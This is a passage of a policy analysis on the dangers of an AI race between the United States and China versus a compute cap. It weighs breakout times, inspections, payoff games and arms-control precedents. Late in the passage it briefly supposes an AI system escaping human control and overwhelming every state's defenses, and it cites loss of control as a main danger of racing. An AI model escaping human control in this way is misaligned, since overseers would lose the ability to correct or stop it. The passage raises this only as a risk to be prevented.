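Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into three kinds: losing it, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. On war, they worry that a race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. They also warn that if one side had secretly broken into the other's military networks, both governments could enter a confrontation expecting to win, a danger that did not arise when states compared missile counts.

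Much of their case against racing rests on loss of control, since they doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over its AI program. On that view, a cap could be somewhat more likely than a race to end in war and still be safer overall. They are not confident about caps either, because they question whether states would accept the necessary monitoring and expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more faith in shared research on AI safety.

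They also question whether open racing is the right baseline. In their view, China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but loud American talk of a race could push it into one. If so, trying and failing to negotiate a cap could do harm by convincing each side that the other was determined to win, whereas not trying might lead to competition milder than an all-out race.

### How much time a crisis leaves

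Suppose two states, A and B, are racing, and their warships collide while A is still two years from a decisive AI system. B has two years to spy, negotiate or catch up, and no reason to attack that week. If A is three weeks away, B has almost no time to do any of these. A race moves from the first situation to the second, so its most dangerous period comes near the end and may be fairly brief.

Under a cap with a three-month breakout time, every crisis has a three-month deadline, whether it happens in the first year or the tenth. Any one crisis may be less dangerous than the end of a race, because A is probably not breaking out, but the two states have to get through many such crises instead of the end of one race. A cap with a two-year breakout time would avoid both problems, so the comparison depends much more on the breakout time than on whether an agreement exists.

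### What an accusation means

In an open race, B can complain that A's project is dangerous, but A has broken no agreement. This gives governments room to do nothing. B's leaders can tell their public that A's latest model is worrying but lawful, and nobody expects them to respond within days.

A compute cap makes it harder for B to do nothing about a suspected violation by A, because once B has formally accused A, inaction makes B look weak and the agreement look worthless. MIRI's draft agreement would also permit force against a violator. But a cap gives A a way to prove that it is below a dangerous level, which it cannot do in a race because nobody has agreed what that level is. This tradeoff makes a cap more stable than racing when inspectors have time to finish, but probably less stable when they do not.

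A state's withdrawal from an agreement can also leave its legal obligations in dispute. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so governments still disagree about whether it left lawfully. If A left a compute cap during a crisis, B could treat A's next training run as illegal even though A claimed the right to carry it out.

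If a cap collapsed, the race that followed would begin under worse conditions than an ordinary race. In an ordinary race, competition builds up over years, and each side gets used to the other's progress. After a collapse, both states would resume at once, with a fresh grievance and possibly with their forces on alert. Even if the cap ended on schedule, Finke warns, developers who expected it to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a burst of development. Inspectors would then see signs of a coming breakout at every major data center, though most of the preparations would be legal.

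### When restraint is the better choice

Whether states would keep a cap at all depends partly on how they value winning. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the problem to a small game for RAND. Two countries each choose a cautious pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into safety. Exactly one of them will reach AGI first. The game has four quantities:

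- V is the value of reaching AGI first.
- U is the value of coming second.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the loss that both countries suffer if either accelerates, for example from an accident or a war.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. Accelerating alone raises that chance from one half to 1 − x, so the head start is worth

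(0.5 − x)(V − U)

If this is more than c, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual caution. If it is less than c, they face a coordination game, in which caution is the best answer to caution.

If V is 10, U is 2 and x is 0.2, the head start is worth 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. The table shows what one country can expect when the shared loss is smaller or larger than 2.4.

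| What happens | Shared loss of 1 | Shared loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| This country is cautious alone | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

In the middle column, accelerating gives a higher payoff whether the rival is cautious (7.4 versus 6) or accelerates (5 versus 2.6). In the right-hand column, accelerating against a cautious rival lowers the payoff from 6 to 5.4. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because doing so raises its payoff from 0.6 to 3.

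Cooperation is therefore possible in the right-hand column, but not secure. By Schelling's threshold, a country should accelerate if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that its rival will. If the shared loss is 6, the threshold rises to 60 percent.

Breakout time and inspections affect x. If B can detect A's violation quickly and catch up, x might be 0.4, and the head start is worth only 0.8. Restraint is then possible even with a shared loss of 1, and with a shared loss of 3 the threshold is 73 percent. If breakout is short and detection slow, x might fall to 0.1. The head start is then worth 3.2, and even with both governments' views of AI's dangers unchanged, the right-hand column becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

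In a second version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress along the way. With a shared loss of 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, restraint holds if each country's payoff per round is about 0.16 higher from caution than from accelerating alone. If the chance of AGI is 50 percent, the payoff from caution has to be 1.4 higher. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to agree early and to stop well short of the prohibited level.

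The game simplifies a great deal. It assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and know them, and that AGI always arrives, so the cautious choice is a slower race rather than a true cap. *Against racing to AGI* uses a similar game to criticize the case for racing. In the version it attributes to supporters of a race, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The paper argues that wars, accidents and misuse make racing much less attractive than these payoffs suggest. If they reduce the payoff for racing alone to below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, and the case for racing depends on being nearly sure that the rival will race.

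Root's game of mutual sabotage is also a prisoner's dilemma. Adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible strengthens the incentive to compete, and so does repeating the game. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to others. Abraham and colleagues also conclude that a shared danger has to outweigh the prize. In their game, however, repetition can support restraint if each side can see the other cheat and punish it by accelerating. Whether repeated contact would help the United States and China probably depends on whether each can detect and punish the other's cheating.

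### A cap that deters but does not protect

Gan's model compares an agreement with a race more directly. A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival fails to respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, with 0.9 coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from savings on development.

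A cheater that B catches in time ends up in a race worth 1.0. Because this is much worse than 2.5, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of timely detection to eliminate the average gain from cheating. At that detection rate, 68 percent of breakouts would still succeed. A 32 percent chance of being caught may be enough to deter a government that calculates calmly, but it offers little protection against one that panics in a crisis or values winning more than Gan assumes.

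Governments that want a cap most because they fear AI might also have the most trouble enforcing it by threatening to race. Gan's main example uses fairly mild estimates of the risk of catastrophe. When he substitutes the much higher risks from the scenario behind his model, B would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably end in disaster for everyone. A can work this out, so B's threat to resume training no longer deters A. The threat becomes believable again only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the growth of computing power has made the agreement too expensive to monitor.

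### The argument that arms control does not fit AI

In all these games, the rival might comply. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject that possibility for China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They expect the Chinese Communist Party to ignore any limit at home while American courts enforce it in the United States, and they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in advanced chips and models. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and to deny China chips, software and expertise.

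They also argue that treating AI as a weapon to be counted and capped is a category error, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector would see no change. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of the essay that contains this argument.) The objection is a good one against a treaty on military uses of AI, but it is weaker against a compute cap, which limits the size of a training run whatever the model is for.

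They also say that computing hours cannot be inspected or limited, yet their own plan needs strict control over chips, including those already sold. Export controls don't need China's consent, but the cases in the essay suggest they would leak as well. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

The argument about unequal enforcement is harder to answer. An American company that broke the cap would have to worry about employees, journalists and judges, while a Chinese company would worry mainly about the Party. Inspections can narrow this difference, and American satellites did find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a small team working on better algorithms would be harder to find. If American officials share this view and put the chance of Chinese cheating close to 100 percent, racing is their best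 choice in every game above, however dangerous they think AI is.

Dodge and Hochberg say little about what China would do as the United States pulled ahead. In the model of preventive war, a growing American lead makes an attack worthwhile for China. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that American strength would deter an attack. Frelinger and Mueller's resilience plan does not rely on either outcome, since it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

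### Putting numbers on the comparison

Whether a compute cap is safer than open racing can depend on the breakout time. Suppose serious crises occur in 10 percent of years and open racing carries a 3 percent yearly risk of armed conflict. If a cap has a long breakout time and 10 percent of crises turn into armed conflict, the yearly risk is 1 percent. If the breakout time is short and 50 percent of crises turn into armed conflict, the yearly risk is 5 percent.

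| Condition | Risk of conflict per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cap with a long breakout time | 1% | 10% |
| Open racing | 3% | 26% |
| Cap with a short breakout time | 5% | 40% |

A compute cap is safer than open racing if fewer than 30 percent of crises under the cap end in conflict, and riskier if more than 30 percent do.

Nobody knows any of these numbers. Past crises are some guide to how often new ones will occur, although the count depends on the definition of a crisis, and a cap could add new crises over disputed violations. The 10 and 50 percent figures are guesses about an agreement that has never existed. The record of crises between nuclear powers makes 50 percent look high for an open attack, but governments in those crises were not facing a three-month deadline. The 3 percent figure for racing is also a guess. If racing also produced a crisis in one year out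 of ten, 30 percent of those crises would have to end in conflict, which looks high given the same record. The annual risk could be lower than 3 percent, or racing could cause more crises.

A race probably becomes more dangerous as one side nears the finish, and a cap becomes more dangerous as better algorithms and additional chips shorten breakout time. If breakout time under a ten-year cap starts long but becomes short after five years, the total risk of conflict would be 26 percent, the same as for ten years of racing.

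A cap is meant to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe as well as the risk of war. In Gan's scenario, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed, 27 percent if they first pause together for a year while continuing safety research, and 7 percent if they pause for two years. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes. If it lasts until the second country also finishes, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 percent. Someone who accepts the more hopeful figures should prefer even a fairly unstable cap to a race, but someone who thinks AI accidents are unlikely should weigh mainly the risk of war, and support a cap only if its breakout time will stay long.

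## Measures that reduce the pressure to act first

States that negotiate a compute cap largely determine its breakout time when they decide how many chips and which stored models each may keep. If breakout time still turns out to be short, they can respond faster, reduce what a state gains by going first, and make innocent activity easier to recognize. Most of these measures have precedents in earlier arms control, though nobody has tried them on an agreement to limit AI training.

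### Inspections within days

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed timetable for its challenge inspections.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The treaty's council may block the request | 12 hours after receiving it |
| The host state receives notice | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| The host lets the team into the site | 108 hours after landing |
| The team inspects | Up to 84 hours |
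| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to base |
| The team submits a final report | 30 days after the inspection |

A team that landed a day after the request and used all the time allowed would finish on the ninth day and report a few days later. Confirmation would then take about two weeks, compared with six in the three-month breakout example. In that example, B was two weeks late if it prepared its response in advance but waited for confirmation. With the faster inspection, it would have two weeks to spare. If B waited for the final report, it would again be more than a week late.

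The convention's voting rule also prevents delay. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council vote to stop it, whereas MIRI's draft requires consensus to start one. Between two rivals, the convention's rule would amount to an automatic right to inspect, so they would need some other way to prevent abuse. New START used a quota, allowing the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. A quota also makes a visit feel less like an accusation. No country has used the convention's challenge inspections, but American and Russian inspectors routinely visited each other's bases for about nine years. Those visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022, with the two countries at odds over Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume.

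The convention's timetable suits chemicals better than computing. Chemical weapons leave traces, but A could delete a partly trained model and its logs in minutes. The convention also lets a host protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, and in a data center the computers hold most of the evidence. A cap would need devices installed beforehand that keep a record A cannot alter. Inspectors who got in on the fifth day could then find out what the chips had been doing on the first day.

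The two sides may still disagree about what the inspectors found. The United States and the Soviet Union took such disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum they set up in 1972. The Soviets complained there that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view. The Americans explained that the shelters protected construction work from bad weather, and in 1977 they cut the shelters' size by about half. The commission could not settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute, because it had no power to overrule either government.

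The joint commission in the Iran nuclear deal could rule on disputes over inspectors' access. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree within 14 days, the commission's eight members had seven more days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept such a vote about its own data centers. They might accept a panel of engineers, chosen in advance, that answered only a factual question, such as whether a cluster had exceeded the training limit. A government that had broken the limit could still reject the panel's answer, but this would be more awkward if it had helped choose the panel.

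### Deciding on the response beforehand

Governments can also lose weeks arguing about what to do once they have the facts. The Iran deal shortened this delay by letting a veto restore sanctions rather than block them. After a participant formally complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognize them, so the rule saved time but did not produce agreement.

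Members of a compute cap could agree on a ladder of responses, in which each suspicion that stays unresolved leads to a stronger measure. A false alarm could also lead to these stronger measures if it isn't settled. The table uses invented rates, starting from the earlier figure of 24 false alarms a year at 200 honest sites. In ordinary times, A's explanation settles four out of five alarms, and an inspection settles 95 percent of the rest. In a crisis, false alarms are three times as frequent, explanations settle only half of them, and A turns away half of the inspectors.

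| Response | False alarms in an ordinary year | False alarms in one month of crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A explains the activity | 24 | 6 |
| Inspectors visit the site | About 5 | 3 |
| Both sides switch off an equal number of chips | About 0.2 | 1.5 |

A false alarm would reach the third step about once in four years in ordinary times, but once or twice in a month during a crisis. Members who had tested the ladder only in quiet years would therefore think it much safer than it is. If the next step were an automatic attack, a false alarm could start a war.

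Automatic steps should therefore stop at measures a government can undo within hours, such as a matched pause. Stronger measures should require a new decision by each country's leaders, although this loses some of the time the ladder saved. Leaders may also refuse to carry out a response their predecessors agreed to. If A expects that, it will take the trigger less seriously.

### Matching a violation

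A gains less from a breakout if B may lawfully resume training at once, without a notice period. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, which capped battleships at 35,000 tons, included a limited version of this right. If a country outside the treaty built larger ships, the members could do so too. In early 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan, which had walked out of the negotiations, whether it was exceeding the limit. When Japan would not say, the three countries raised their own limit to 45,000 tons that summer. Japan was in fact building the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons.

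The clause let the members respond in proportion without first abandoning all limits. They had time to ask questions and wait because a battleship took years to build. Under a cap with a three-month breakout time, B would have to decide within days whether silence from A justified a restart.

Proportional matching can also turn a small mistake into a race. If A exceeds the training limit by accident, B might overestimate the excess by 20 percent and match its estimate, and A might then make the same error about B. After ten such responses, the excess is about six times its original size, although neither side wanted to race. If each side matched only 80 percent of its estimate, the excess would slowly shrink, but a side that cheated deliberately might keep part of its lead.

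Limits enforced in the chips would slow A's breakout. In Aarne and Petrie's model, verification was still the better option in most cases, because B's locked chips would delay its response to a cheater. Designers could have the locks open for every member once an agreed number of members certify a violation. B could then respond quickly, but a false certification or a successful hack would unlock all the chips under the cap at the same time.

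### Advance notice

A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that a test doesn't look like an attack. Under a compute cap, A could give similar notice of chip deliveries, cooling repairs, camera restarts and unusually large customer jobs.

In the earlier calculation, 45 alarms were real and 95 were false, so an alarm implied a 32 percent chance of cheating. If A gave notice of four out of five of the innocent events that set off alarms, only 19 false alarms would occur without prior notice, and an alarm without prior notice would imply a 70 percent chance of cheating. B could then concentrate on fewer cases with better evidence.

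But a cheater can send notices too. If A disguised half of its violations as maintenance, there would be only a 54 percent chance that an unannounced alarm meant cheating, and 23 percent of the announced events that set off an alarm would be violations. B would have to check some of the announced work without warning to keep A from using the notices as cover.

A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be a submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated his nuclear command briefcase. A's notices would be equally useless if they went to B's foreign ministry but never reached the B analysts who monitor A's power use.

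Some events, such as pump failures, can't be announced in advance, and announcing an urgent security patch would alert hackers to the flaw. In a crisis, A may also hesitate to say where it is moving its chips, because B could use that information to choose targets.

### What the United States and China have agreed

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and incident channel and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*. Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House did not say what would count as an AI incident.

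Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the two countries held their first exchange on AI during trade talks just before the summit. The next was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the American side to raise pre-release safety checks for advanced models and human authority over important decisions. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no separate date and had not said who would staff the incident channel or what either side should do after an alert.

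Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and reached their understanding on human control of major military decisions. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump said they also favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), also includes a plan to map out steps toward "strategic stability".

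As of early December 2026, no result of the November AI dialogue appears to be public. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the dialogue. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

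None of these understandings limits AI training. KSL reported that Trump said in September the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

An incident channel would still be useful if the two countries later agreed to a cap. In the crisis at sea, A could use it to report the cooling fault within minutes. B would hear A's explanation sooner but would still have to check it. The channel would help only if A used it and B answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreed list of reportable incidents, with regular practice calls,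 might make a refusal less likely, but it would not stop a government that wanted to show anger from refusing.

### Making it bearable to come second

Better communication does little to reassure a government that believes it will be helpless if its rival builds AGI first. Two proposals from RAND researchers try to make that outcome less frightening. One, Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, would prepare the United States to ride out the arrival of AGI even if another country got there first. The United States would protect its AI industry from attack and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, which the rival might otherwise be tempted to use.

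In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen its society against AI-related threats. He considers this last measure the most important. It includes protecting power grids and other infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing for disasters. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium and compares it to the guaranteed retaliation behind the nuclear peace.

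The reciprocal-fear game shows why stronger defenses could help. In the version with accident risk, B's payoff from letting its rival build alone was −100, and the threshold for breaking out was one third. If defenses improved that payoff to −70, the threshold would rise to two thirds. At −60, which is also the payoff when both sides break out, B would have no reason to break out first, however suspicious it was.

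Resilience would remove the motive for preventive attack only if it offset most of the rival's gain from breakout. In the earlier model, A's finished system cut B's chance of winning a war by 30 percentage points. If B was sure of the breakout and attacking carried a penalty of 1, B would prefer peace only if the drop were smaller than about 5.5 points, so its defenses would have to cancel more than four fifths of A's gain. A smaller improvement in defenses would still help when B was unsure about the breakout, because B would need stronger evidence before it attacked.

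Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. He expects many advantages to take years to appear, because scientists would have to test new discoveries and factories would have to make new products. If he is right, B has time to adapt after A takes the lead. He accepts that leaders might panic if a single decisive threshold appeared. A compute cap makes such panic more likely, because it sets a specific threshold and gives both governments reason to believe that the system beyond it is dangerous enough to prohibit.

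Defenses can also look like preparations for attack, which is partly why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses. If A became able to withstand B's cyberattacks and new weapons, B might wonder whether A was getting ready to break out. Both sides could reduce this worry by building defenses at a similar pace, but each government would have to reveal some of its weaknesses to prove it was doing so.

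Neither proposal would protect a state from a rival's system that escaped human control and overwhelmed everyone's defenses. People who consider this the main danger of superintelligence would want to stop such a system from being built, which Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not attempt. Mazarr's call for continued investment in AI would also need to change under a cap. The United States could still fund defenses and better uses of permitted models, but not the training of prohibited ones.

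A promise never to attack would also weaken enforcement, because a government that made it would have to rely on sanctions and its own ability to resume training. Mazarr acknowledges that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

India and Pakistan have made a narrower promise that might suit a cap better. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, despite fighting several times in that period. States that join a cap could likewise agree not to attack declared data centers as long as inspectors had access to them. Hidden sites would have no protection. Because expelling the inspectors would end the protection, a host would have a reason to let them stay in a crisis, when it would otherwise be most tempted to expel them.
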